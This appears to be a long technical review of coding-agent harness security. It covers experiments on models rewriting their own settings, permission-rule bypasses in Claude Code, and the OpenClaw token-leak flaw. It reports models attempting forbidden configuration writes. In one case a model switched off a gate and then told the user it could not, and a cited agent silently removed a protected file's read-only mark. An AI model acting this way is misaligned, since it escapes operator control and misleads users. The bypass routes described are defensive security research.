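Hossain and Mahmud wrote eighteen requests, six of them direct, in which the user names a forbidden change. In six indirect requests, the user asks for an outcome, and a forbidden change is the shortest way to get it. For example, one user wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, which means making the agent listen on the local network. The other six are controls, in which the user asks for a legitimate change that should succeed. Every request includes permission for the agent to change its settings, because the model declined in early trials without it.

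They ran the requests under six conditions, or arms. One had no defence. Three relied on instructions in the prompt. Of these, one forbade changes to the six fields by name, one forbade the six effects without naming any field, and one did both. The last two arms used the floor. The tool descriptions never mentioned it in one arm and named the protected fields in the other, as they do in the released product.

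For each case, the researchers recorded separately whether the model attempted a forbidden write and whether the file contained a forbidden value at the end. They identified attempts from the input to the settings tool and ignored what the model told the user. Relying on the model's statements would have been misleading in one case, where it switched off a gate and then told the user that it could not. The researchers also confirmed beforehand that all six forbidden writes would succeed without the floor, because a write that could never succeed would have looked like restraint by the model.

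The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which received each request six times in most arms. The table shows its results.

| Defence | Indirect requests: attempted | Indirect requests: saved | Direct requests: attempted | Direct requests: saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
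| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Floor, not mentioned to the model | 3 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Floor, with protected fields named | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 25 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

#### What the models did

With no defence, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden value in 25 of 72 cases. In 17 of these, the user had asked for that exact change. The eight indirect cases are more worrying because the user had asked for an outcome and may not have realised what that would require. On the wifi request, the model opened the agent to the local network in five of six passes. The incident that prompted the study did not recur, as the model never saved a wider write permission in 24 passes of the request to create a file.

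Each prompt worked only against requests that used its own vocabulary. The prompt that named the fields cut forbidden writes on direct requests from 17 of 36 to none, but made no real difference on indirect requests, where they went from 8 to 10. The prompt that named the effects stopped all forbidden writes on indirect requests, but 19 of the 36 direct requests still led to one. Using both prompts helped more, though 4 of 36 cases still ended in a forbidden write, compared with 12 of 36 with no defence in the same run. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares a prohibition with the words of the request, not with the effect of the change.

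That is a plausible reading of a small sample. A developer who writes both a prohibition and the requests to test it will probably use the same words in both, which will make the prohibition look more effective than it is.

With the floor in place, no forbidden values were saved in 167 cases, including tests on GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model, although the models attempted a forbidden write in 65 of them. The floor did not seem to interfere with legitimate changes. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 22 of 35 control requests with the unmentioned floor, 20 of 32 with the released version, and 21 of 36 with no defence.

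Seventeen further requests, written to find gaps in the floor, produced the same pattern. Without the floor, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden value in 31 of 51 cases. Across both versions of the floor, it tried to in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. Hossain and Mahmud also ran the original requests once each on two newer Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Without the floor, Sonnet saved a forbidden value on four of five indirect requests and Haiku on one of five. With it, the two models made 15 attempts in 24 cases and saved no forbidden values.

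#### Why attempts need their own count

The 65 attempts are more informative than the zero in 167 cases because they show that the models tried to make writes that the floor refuses. The zero was predictable from the floor's code, which is a few lines that refuse certain writes.

Without a count of attempted harmful writes, a safeguard that blocks them all looks the same as one that never faced any. In a separate Dispach test, an agent reads six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models produced no harmful writes, but Hossain and Mahmud counted the attempts and found none. The models had ignored the pages, so Dispach's write gate had nothing to block.

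Attempts also indicate what would happen if the safeguard failed. When the tool descriptions did not mention the floor, GPT-5.6 Luna attempted forbidden writes in 26 of 72 cases, about as often as it did without any defence (25 of 72). The model's own restraint therefore added little, and a gap in the floor would have let most of those writes through. Someone who looked only at outcomes might have thought that the model's caution was also preventing forbidden writes, when only the tool was blocking them.

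#### Limits of the evidence

The guarantee covers only writes made through one tool. An agent that can run commands can change the file without that tool, and the floor even lets an agent enable command-running for itself. Hossain and Mahmud say that anyone relying on the floor must not give the agent a command shell. Most coding agents can't meet this condition because they need a shell to run tests, so a check like this could be only one part of their protection.

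The sample is also small. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went through the main arms more than once, and each type of request had only six wordings. Repeated runs of the same request tend to give the same result, so 36 cases provide about as much information as six independent ones. The small sample makes the exact rates for the prompts uncertain, but it matters little for the floor, whose behaviour follows from its code.

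A bug in Dispach also affected every run. Once the model had made its first tool call in a turn, Dispach placed the user's message after the calls made in response to it. This badly confused Sonnet, which stated in 23 of its 36 replies that someone had made the change before the user asked. GPT-5.6 Luna never mentioned the order. Hossain and Mahmud found the bug only by recording what Dispach sent to the models, and they expect that some counts may change when they repeat the tests.

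Other evidence supports the finding that written prohibitions are unreliable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent whose instructions contained a policy on protected files. During a large rewrite, the agent removed the read-only mark from a protected file and never told the user.

### How many projects carry such settings

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined the agent configuration in 3,171 public projects on GitHub. Of these, 2,660 were setups that combined several kinds of component. The other 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and sometimes scripts.

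Files that help control the agent were common in the setups. About 40% had configuration for MCP servers in the project, and 20% had either a settings file or hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments. If an agent can edit these files without a check, the project has the same basic weakness that VS Code had before it was fixed.

Kapner and colleagues also looked for risky contents and found at least one security exposure in 409 setups (15.4%). They counted three kinds, which overlap:

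| Exposure | Setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server package with no fixed version, so the code that runs can change | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% of those with MCP configuration |
| A skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% of those with skills |
| A settings file that lets the agent run a broad class of commands without asking | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% of those with settings or hooks |

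The last two rows come closest to the Copilot case, because they concern permissions that are distributed with the project's files. Together they account for 165 setups, or 6.2%. Someone who downloads one of these projects may be accepting another person's decision about what the agent can do without asking.

These figures count what the files declare. Kapner and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the declarations, and a sandbox or company policy might make many of them harmless. The sample over-represents projects that advertise their agent tooling and leaves out those with little or no configuration, so the shares would be lower across all of GitHub.

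The researchers also had to remove 62 findings after discovering that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles one type of broad rule differently than they had assumed. They had written a second program to check the first, but it missed the error because it contained the same misunderstanding.

### Protecting the settings

Teams have a good reason to keep agent settings in the project. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can put its permission settings under version control with the code and give every developer the same rules. The remedies differ in how much of this convenience they preserve.

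#### Protected paths

Protected paths, as in VS Code's guard, keep nearly all the convenience of settings that an agent can edit. The files stay where they are, the agent can still propose changes to them, and a developer working alone needs no administrator. However, the protection depends on the list of paths being complete and on the tools checking it.

Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the approval step for sensitive files is not guaranteed to stop commands or other tools from changing them, and that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass it. A sandbox can limit what commands may write, but Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that VS Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and rely on the approval system. A settings file therefore needs both controls, the sandbox to restrict commands and the approval step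 to check edits made with the built-in tools.

Protected paths, like the alerts from pinned tool definitions, depend on someone reading each prompt, including the rare one about the agent's own rules.

#### Settings outside the workspace

Moving the settings out of the project folder removes the need to list every sensitive file in it, provided that the agent's tools cannot write outside that folder. In the original VS Code flaws, the user's personal settings were already outside the workspace, but the agent could edit them until Microsoft confined the agent's editing tool. Dispach's agent got around a similar boundary by adding a folder to its list of writable locations, so that list needs protection too.

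The order of precedence among a harness's settings can also undo the benefit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads personal settings from the user's home directory and shared settings from the project, and the project's settings take precedence when the two conflict. A looser setting in the project folder may therefore override a cautious one in the home directory. Claude Code also saves some answers to permission prompts as rules in a local file in the project, although Anthropic requires an extra trust step if that file is under version control.

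One compromise is to let project files tighten the rules but not loosen them. Claude Code partly does this. Since version 2.1.257, according to Kapner and colleagues, it has ignored project settings that would switch off permission prompts altogether. Applying this approach to every setting would be harder because software cannot always determine which of two values is stricter. Hossain and Mahmud gave this reason for refusing all new values for five fields.

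VS Code uses Workspace Trust to address a related problem. A project that the user has not trusted opens in a restricted mode with agents disabled, which gives the user a chance to inspect settings that arrived with the code. However, the decision to trust covers a whole folder, and the folder's contents can change later. Microsoft advises checking the project's MCP configurations before trusting it, because the servers they define can start without a separate prompt afterward.

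#### Settings that an administrator manages

The third approach puts an administrator in control of the most important rules. In Claude Code, the administrator's settings override all others, including command-line options. Anthropic tells administrators to put these settings in a file in a system directory. The file can disable the mode that skips permission prompts, and it can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. If those rules are ignored, an agent could still edit the project's settings file, but the permission rules in it would have no effect.

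This would have blocked the consequence of the Copilot flaw without anyone having to list the sensitive files. It relies on the operating system to keep the agent out of the system directory, which should work if the agent runs under an account without administrator rights. A developer working alone could do the same by creating the file as an administrator and running the agent as a normal user. The arrangement reduces flexibility, since developers whose project has an unusual need have to ask whoever controls the file. An overly strict file may also tempt people to use another tool.

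Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar controls for Copilot in VS Code. An organisation can disable permission levels it considers too loose, require the sandbox, and remove the user's option to turn it off. These controls work only in a harness that enforces them. VS Code can also run Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft therefore disables both wherever those settings apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. An administrator who allows either agent has to configure its limits separately, because Copilot's restrictions do not carry over.

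## Permission answers that can change the rules

An answer to a permission prompt should settle one action, such as whether the agent may run a test. Policy administration, the right to change the rules, is a much larger power. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents in which the right to answer prompts can include the right to change the rules. They also worked out how much power over the rules a harness can safely give to someone trusted only to answer prompts.

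### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule always produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Most calls that no rule covers also produce a prompt, but the agent can read project files without one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a deny rule overrides any allow rule that covers the same call.

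Claude Code stores these rules in several tiers: the administrator's managed tier, command-line options, local settings for one project, shared project settings, the user's personal settings and the current session. It merges permission rules across tiers instead of applying the usual order of precedence. If a developer's personal settings deny an action, a project file that allows it cannot override the denial.

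### Why people delegate the prompts

Permission prompts interrupt work, and people stop reading them. According to *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, Anthropic's engineers found that developers approve 93% of prompts without careful review. A high approval rate suggests that many prompts take attention without changing the outcome, but it does not by itself show carelessness, since most requests may well be harmless.

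"Always allow" answers are the simplest remedy for repeated permission prompts. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the developer can approve that run or tell it to stop asking about that test command. Claude Code saves a "stop asking" answer as a rule for the whole repository if it concerns a shell command or a website, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. It offers these options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. A developer who chooses one approves the request and changes the policy at the same time, which is fine because the developer has the right to do both.

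Developers also let other parties answer permission requests for them. In Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the handler for a permission request can be a script, a web service or a language model. OpenAI added a similar feature to Codex because users asked for it, according to *Add PermissionRequest hooks support*. Their requests included scripts that decide by themselves and outside interfaces that relay a person's decision. *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine* (2026) describes teams that want decisions to depend on context or to involve a company's governance systems. Phone apps simply keep a long session moving while its owner is away from the desk.

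*Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on every Claude Code plan. In that mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, so fewer permission prompts reach anyone. Unattended sessions and company approval services still need a person or program to answer the remaining prompts.

### Deciding and administering

Fei and colleagues found that when someone other than the developer running Claude Code answered its permission prompts, the reply could include a change to the developer's rules, and Claude Code would apply and save that change.

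Anthropic's documentation states that a permission answer cannot override a deny rule. Practitioners relied on this, and *Claude Code Hooks Explained* tells readers that hooks can tighten the policy but never weaken it. Claude Code did check each call against the rules in force at that moment, but an earlier answer could have changed the rules the operator wrote, so the guarantee did not hold over a series of decisions. Claude Code acted as a confused deputy because it used its own access to the settings on behalf of a party that had none.

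The researchers tested all four routes by which outside answers reach Claude Code, with six scripted runs for each set-up. In every run where the answer carried a rule change, the agent went on to do something the operator had forbidden. It never did so when the same approval came without a rule change. Two live Claude models gave the same result, taking the forbidden action in 24 of 24 runs with a rule change and in none of the 24 without one. The rule changes never overrode rules in the managed tier.

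Claude Code's sandbox did not contain the damage, because it takes its limits from the same rules as the permission check. One change to the policy could therefore defeat both controls, a common-cause failure. The change also remained in effect after the session ended. Claude Code does not record who or what added a rule, so an operator who later read the rules file could not tell whether a person or a plugin had made the change.

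Older systems deliberately separate the right to approve requests from the right to change the rules. In SELinux, a security system for Linux, asking for a decision and loading a new policy are separate operations. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, lets users create a role only from permissions they already hold. In the 1970s, the database System R recorded who granted each privilege, and only that person could revoke it. These systems grant administrative rights explicitly, whereas in Claude Code, parties allowed to approve requests acquired those rights as a side effect.

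Whether this was a flaw is debatable. Anthropic introduced rule updates deliberately, so that hooks could handle "always allow" answers, and a plugin that runs code on the operator's machine may be able to edit the settings file anyway. But a remote service or phone app often runs no code there, and the operator may have trusted it with single decisions for that reason. Anthropic has also fixed three earlier bugs in which a hook's answer got past a deny or ask rule, so it evidently takes the promise seriously.

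### The condition for a safe filter

Rejecting every rule change would close the gap, but people who answer through a relay could then no longer use "always allow". Fei and colleagues therefore ask which changes a harness can accept. They use the term "filter" for the component that accepts or rejects a change.

Let a policy R be all the rules in force, and let M(R) be the set of actions that at least one check refuses under R. The checks include the permission check and any sandbox that reads the rules. Ask rules add no actions to M(R), because the answering party can approve those calls itself.

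A run starts from the operator's policy, R₀. Each answer may propose an update. If the filter accepts it, the update produces the next policy, and if the filter rejects it, the policy stays as it was. The filter is safe if no sequence of answers, even from several parties acting together, can ever permit an action in M(R₀). This is true exactly when every policy R that a run can reach satisfies

M(R) ⊇ M(R₀).

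The set of refused actions may grow, but it must always include every action the operator's rules refused at the start. If one of those actions were removed, an answering party could approve it the next time the agent asked.

#### An example with two rules

Suppose the operator writes one deny rule, A, against reading a file of passwords, so R₀ contains only A. A security plugin then adds a second deny rule, B, against publishing software packages. The policy now contains A and B, and the plugin may propose another change.

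| The plugin's proposal | Actions refused afterwards | Is M(R₀) still covered? | Filter without authorship records | Filter with authorship records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a deny rule against uploading files | Reading passwords, publishing, uploading | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Remove B | Reading passwords | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| Remove A | Publishing | No | Reject | Reject |

Removing B would do no harm, since the operator never asked for it. But a filter with no record of who wrote each rule must still reject the proposal, because the policy and the proposal would look the same if the operator had written both rules before the plugin arrived. In that case, removing B would take away one of the operator's own restrictions.

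### What a harness can accept without authorship records

The example generalises to the first of two bounds. A filter that does not know who wrote the rules is safe only if every update it accepts keeps every current refusal in place:

M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R),

where u(R) is the policy after update u. Such a filter is safe because each step preserves all the refusals from the step before, back to R₀. It cannot accept anything more, because any policy it meets might be the one the operator started with.

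A filter that receives only the proposed update can accept it only if the condition holds for every possible policy. If the filter can also read the current rules, the condition has to hold only for those, so the filter can accept more updates, such as removing a deny rule when another deny rule covers the same actions.

It can be hard to confirm that the remaining rules cover a deleted one. Suppose an operator has three deny rules for file names: one for names that begin with "a", one for the name "a" alone, and one for "a" followed by at least one more character. Deleting the first rule doesn't change which names are denied, because the other two together cover all the same names, though neither does alone. A program that compared the deleted rule with each remaining rule separately would not detect that it was covered.

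In that example, the part after the "a" is either empty or not, which gives two cases. A pattern with n such gaps has 2ⁿ combinations of empty and filled gaps, and different rules may cover different combinations. Fei and colleagues prove that the exact check is coNP-hard when patterns mix two or more kinds of wildcard (symbols that stand for unspecified text). They show that a fast method for checking deletions could also be used to decide quickly whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables, which is a known hard problem. No known algorithm solves every case of such problems quickly.

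The difficulty disappears when rules use only one kind of wildcard, because the remaining rules then cover a deleted pattern only if one of them covers it alone. Claude Code's rules for shell commands use one kind, but its rules for file paths use three. For file paths, a harness can be set to accept a deletion only when a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. This test is fast and never accepts a harmful deletion, though it may reject some harmless ones.

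The harness also has to run the test separately for each set of tiers that a session might load. Otherwise, a rule that expires tonight could seem to make a permanent one redundant. When two otherwise safe filters pooled all the tiers, they lost an operator's restriction in 238 and 51 of 20,000 simulated runs.

### What authorship records add

If the harness records who wrote each rule, each party can lift its own restrictions without touching anyone else's. Write R_c for the rules that party c wrote. The filter accepts an update from party e if

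M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

In the example, the security plugin may remove B because that leaves the operator's part of the policy unchanged, but it may not remove A because that would shrink the operator's part. Both bounds are tight, meaning that no safe filter with the same information could accept more.

The records have to distinguish between any two parties that need protection from each other. If they only separate the operator's rules from everyone else's, the operator is safe, but a phone relay could remove the security plugin's rule B. The filter must also compare each author's rules separately. If it checked only who was responsible for a refusal at the moment of a change, a party could get around it by first copying someone else's rule under its own name.

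A harness can enforce almost all of this without comparing patterns, by letting a party delete or replace only the rules that carry its own label. This simpler check blocks some harmless edits to other parties' rules, but in tests it was about a hundred times faster. Every filter tested took at most 1.2 milliseconds per decision, so simplicity is probably a better reason to use labels than speed.

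Labels also help when someone uninstalls a plugin. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, marks each rule from an extension with the extension's name and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops. Claude Code cannot do this reliably. If a plugin and the operator have added the same rule, the two copies look identical in the file, so removing the plugin's rule could delete the operator's.

Authorship records don't help with some checks. For example, a network sandbox may treat its allow rules as a complete list of the sites that programs can reach. Adding a site then lifts a restriction for everyone, no matter who adds it. The harness has to reject such additions or take the list from a source that permission answers can't change.

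### Answers that the harness saves as rules

The party answering a permission request can also change the policy without proposing an update. If it replies "always", the harness writes a rule, which often covers more than the call in question, such as every command that starts with the same word.

Fei and colleagues prove that saving an answer to a permission prompt as an allow rule is safe for every operator's policy in only two designs of the permission check. Either the saved rule never outranks any of the operator's deny rules, or it covers only the exact call in the prompt. Claude Code's permission check meets the first condition because deny rules always override allow rules, however broad the saved rule is. A harness in which later rules override earlier ones must meet the second, since its saved answers come after the operator's rules.

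This limits the usability case for "always allow". People choose the option to avoid approving slight variations of the same command, so a rule that covers only one exact call does little to help them. Where a vendor has a choice, ranking deny rules above every saved answer is the better design because it keeps the convenience.

### Evidence from relays and other agents

To find out how often outside parties can send rule changes, Fei and colleagues read the code of 70 tools that relay Claude Code's prompts to a phone, web page or chat. The tools were Anthropic's Remote Control and every open-source relay above a popularity threshold.

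| What the remote side can send | Tools |
|---|---|
| Rule updates that it writes itself | 5 |
| A choice among updates that Claude Code or the relay proposes | 25 |
| A decision only | 37 |
| Unclear from the code | 3 |

Remote Control is one of the five tools in the first row, and the other four have more than 40,000 GitHub stars combined. The 25 tools in the second row offer "always allow" without letting the remote side write its own rules. Another 37 tools pass on only a yes or a no, so their answers cannot change the rules.

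The researchers then used their bounds to predict whether an operator's restrictions would survive in thirteen permission designs from ten systems. Most of the systems are coding agents. The others include Progent, a research system that applies a model's proposed policy changes only after a solver proves that they narrow the policy, and Koishi, a chatbot framework.

| Predicted and observed result | Designs |
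|---|---|
| Restrictions survive | Claude Code's managed tier; an unused session-only mode in Claude Code; Gemini CLI's extensions; Progent; VS Code's Copilot agent |
| Permission rules survive, but sandbox limits may not | Codex |
| Restrictions can be lost | Claude Code's default answers; Goose; Copilot SDK; opencode 1.19; Gemini CLI's saved answers; DeepSeek Harness; Koishi |

All thirteen predictions were correct. They relied on three facts about each design: what a party may change, how each check combines the rules that match an action, and whether the harness records authors. A product can be safe on one path and unsafe on another, as Gemini CLI's two rows show.

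The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the predictions follow almost by deduction from a correct reading of the three facts. The researchers recorded only five predictions before running the system, and they checked four designs only by reading the source or policy model. Still, the result shows that the three facts are enough for a useful review of a new design. It gives little indication of how common the problem is, because the researchers kept only designs in which an answering party could change something that later decisions depend on.

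### The repair

Fei and colleagues patched local copies of Claude Code by adding a single check to the step that applies and saves changes. All four answer routes lead to this step, and the check would also cover any route that Anthropic adds later. It rejects any update that could reduce what the permission check or the sandbox blocks, and it needs no authorship records.

When the check rejects an update, it also rejects the approval that came with it. Otherwise, Claude Code might run a call that the party approved only together with the update.

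The operator's restrictions held in all 42 runs of the final version, and ordinary "always allow" answers still worked. In the 20,000 simulated runs, the filters that met the bounds lost no restrictions. A filter that protected the permission check but overlooked the sandbox lost a restriction in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Code's current behaviour did so in more than half. Those rates depend on how the researchers generated the random updates, so they are useful for comparing filters but not for estimating the risk to an actual user.

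The repair would inconvenience few plugin authors. Of the 2,227 plugins that the researchers fetched from Anthropic's community marketplace, 253 had a hook that could answer a permission prompt, but only two sent rule updates. Both selected their updates from changes that Claude Code had suggested, and both would keep working. A ban on outside answers would affect all 253, including security tools that use hooks to enforce policy.

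The one difference people who answer through a relay would notice is that an "always allow" answer would last only for the current session if it would also loosen the sandbox. An operator who wants it to last longer would have to add the rule directly. Since so few plugins change rules, a vendor could reasonably adopt this stricter filter first and add authorship records later, when several plugins need to manage their own restrictions at the same time.

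The fix covers only rule changes that arrive with a permission answer, so it does not stop the agent from editing settings files it can write to. It also cannot restrain a plugin whose code already runs with the operator's full privileges. The researchers tested the fix on Linux, but the step it protects is common to all platforms.

### Responses from the vendors

Fei and colleagues report receiving no reply from Anthropic. The flaw was still present in Claude Code 2.1.327, which oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）*, an unofficial Japanese list of versions, dates to 17 November 2026. The list's one-line summaries of the next five versions mention no fix, and neither do the notes for 2.1.333 and 2.1.335 in Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes*, which run to early December. Operators have no good reason to assume that Anthropic changed the behaviour without announcing it, though it may have.

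Anthropic has also been limiting what those who answer permission requests can do. Since 30 October, a hook's approval of an MCP tool call no longer counts in auto mode in some cloud sessions, so the classifier or a permission prompt decides instead. According to Anthropic, a client connected through Remote Control has been unable to move a session to another folder since 9 November.

Until a fix arrives, Fei and colleagues advise operators to keep their deny rules in the managed tier or in a settings file named on the command line, because no permission answer can change either. They also recommend limiting the sandbox's network access to sites that the managed settings allow. Anthropic's 9 November release lets users start Remote Control with a settings file, which should let people who answer from a phone use the command-line option.

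The security policy for opencode describes its permission system as a usability feature, not a security boundary. Even so, opencode's development branch now saves permission answers safely.

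## OpenClaw: one token for conversation and administration

In Claude Code, a party trusted only to answer prompts could also change the rules. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a similar problem. In January 2026, a single login token let its holder talk to the agent, change the agent's limits and run commands on the owner's machine. A flaw in OpenClaw's control page could send that token to a stranger.

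### How OpenClaw is built

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it passed 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks. Owners usually run it on their own computers and talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run commands, edit files, control a browser and send messages for them.

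Its main parts are:

- The gateway, a server that checks logins, stores settings, queues actions for approval and passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the tools.
- The control page, where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. It runs in an ordinary browser, which in January also stored the gateway's token.
- Nodes, which are programs on the owner's computers and phones that run commands for the gateway.
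- Skills, often written by other people, which OpenClaw adds to the text the model reads.

The control page and the nodes connect to the gateway in the same way. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* calls this connection the "single control plane and node transport". The same connection carries chat messages, approvals and changes to settings, so the four zones of the email assistant fit OpenClaw only loosely.

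| Zone | OpenClaw's parts |
|---|---|
| Outside | People who message the agent, websites, authors of skills |
| Workspace | The model's text, and a sandbox if the owner turns it on |
| Checkpoint | The gateway's login, chat connections and routing of tool calls; the nodes |
| Administration | The gateway's settings, tool policy and approval queue; the control page |

The gateway spans the last two zones, and in January one login gave access to both. The browser belongs to administration because it displays the control page and held the token, but it is harder to place than the gateway because it also runs code from every website the owner visits.

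### How the token could leak

The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, had two causes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's own advisory. The control page did not check a gateway address supplied from outside, and it connected to that address automatically on loading. It sent the stored token when it connected, so an owner who had logged in to the control page could lose the token by opening one malicious link.

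Whoever received the token could log in to the owner's gateway, loosen the sandbox and tool policies, and run commands on the machine. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the fix came out in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, three days before the advisory. Since that version, the control page has asked the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. The fix could not protect tokens that had already leaked, so University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advised people who had visited untrusted sites with an older version to replace their tokens. As of 4 February, the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

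### Why listening only locally gave no protection

By default, the gateway listens only on the local machine, so other computers cannot connect to it directly. This is a sensible default, but it relies on every program on the machine acting only for the owner, and a browser also acts for the websites it has open.

The restriction applies only to incoming connections, so it did not stop the control page from sending the token out. It also did not keep attackers from reaching the gateway afterwards. The gateway did not check which website had opened a connection, so a hostile page in the owner's browser could reach it from inside the machine. OpenClaw's advisory describes the browser as the bridge between the attacker and the local gateway.

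A second flaw, which did not involve a stolen token, is probably better evidence that accepting only local connections is a weak boundary. *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (Luz, 2026) reports that the gateway exempted local connections from its limit on password guesses and paired new local devices without asking the owner. Both exemptions made it easier for the owner's own programs to connect, but they also applied to any website in the owner's browser. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

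OpenClaw no longer treats a request as local if it arrives at the local address but shows signs that another machine forwarded it. Such requests now require explicit approval for pairing. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a related flaw that, in some network set-ups, let a caller who could already reach the pairing process pose as local and obtain a lasting administrator's token. A connection's origin is useful extra evidence but a poor substitute for a credential.

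### What the token controlled

Many programs have leaked a token, but this leak was especially damaging because the token also controlled the defences an owner might have expected to contain an intruder. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, attributes the risk partly to the "close coupling between gateway authentication and execution control".

The sandbox and the approval prompts both took their settings from the gateway, and anyone who held the token could change those settings and answer approval requests. Theft of the token was therefore a common-cause failure that let an intruder get past both controls, even if the owner had turned them both on.

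Mav Levin of the security firm depthfirst, who discovered the flaw, told The Hacker News that these defences were "designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM". Someone with the token could skip the model and change the settings directly. Levin thought users might wrongly expect the defences to limit the damage.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, by contrast, treats anyone who logs in to a gateway as a trusted operator and describes approvals as guardrails for that operator's intentions. OpenClaw's post on the project's security record lists, as false alarms, reports that a token holder can do harm. Treating token holders as trusted is a reasonable way to sort bug reports for a program that serves one person, but it is less useful for deciding how much a token should allow, because CVE-2026-25253 could expose the token to someone the owner had never trusted.

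### A design with separate tokens

A safer design would give each power its own credential. The browser would hold only a chat token, which can read conversations and send requests to the agent. Answering approval prompts would require a different token, kept on another device such as the owner's phone. Changing a limit would require an administrator's token and a second confirmation outside the browser, perhaps in an operating-system window on the gateway's machine.

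This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle applied to the settings, and it works only if a thief cannot use the first key to obtain the second. If the gateway in January had asked for confirmation through its own approval queue, the thief could have used the stolen token to approve the request. The second confirmation should also cover every change to a limit, even one that seems to tighten it, as Dispach's floor did for most of its fields. Owners change limits much less often than they approve commands, so they would see few of these prompts and might read them.

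If someone steals the chat token in this design, the damage depends on whether the owner has turned on the limits that the other tokens protect.

| What the thief wants to do | January's token | Chat token, sandbox and prompts off | Chat token, sandbox and prompts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have the agent send messages as the owner | Yes | Yes | Only if no prompt covers it, or the owner approves |
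| Run commands on the owner's machine | Yes | Yes, by asking the agent | Only if the owner approves |
| Answer approval prompts | Yes | No prompts to answer | No |
| Loosen the sandbox or tool policy | Yes | Not directly, but the agent might do it | No |

Even in the last column, the thief can read private conversations and give the agent instructions in the owner's name, so a chat token still needs an expiry date and an easy way to cancel it.

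The third column is closest to OpenClaw's defaults. According to OpenClaw, commands run on the owner's machine without approval prompts by default, a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. TechSpot noted that sandboxing was still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026. The agent also usually runs with its owner's privileges. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a misled agent could in theory alter OpenClaw's own configuration or code and disable its security features. Introducing separate tokens without changing the other defaults would add little protection, because someone who stole the conversation token could still ask the agent for what they wanted.

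### OpenClaw's later changes

OpenClaw already had scopes in January, but the stolen token included the administrative ones. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes the current rules, which distinguish reading, chatting, answering approvals, pairing devices and administration. Changing the configuration requires the administrative scope, even for a command typed into a chat. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* adds that the gateway refuses any type of request that the developers have not assigned a scope, which is a fail-safe default.

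Pairing now limits how a device gains rights. OpenClaw issues each token for a particular device and role. A paired device that asks for wider scopes normally has to wait for a new approval, and the approver cannot grant a scope they lack. Someone who steals a chat token should therefore not be able to use it to gain wider scopes.

The separation is still incomplete. The administrative scope includes all the others, so anyone who steals an administrator's token still gets every power. Many installations also keep a shared token or password, which on several of the gateway's web interfaces grants full operator rights, even to a program that requests fewer.

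Scopes also have to hold everywhere a token can act or obtain another token, and OpenClaw missed some of these places:

- For three releases in February, a client with the shared token could give itself administrative rights before anyone approved its pairing. The planned repair in OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* was to require pairing first.
- A token that covered only pairing could produce an administrator's token for a device that already had administrative approval, according to GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026).
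- Before version 2026.3.24, a client with only chat rights could change who was allowed to message the agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) attributes this to a chat command that did not recheck the client's scopes.

The last flaw would have mattered most if someone had stolen the owner's chat token. The thief could have permanently changed the list of permitted senders, and so kept a way to reach the agent after the owner replaced the token.

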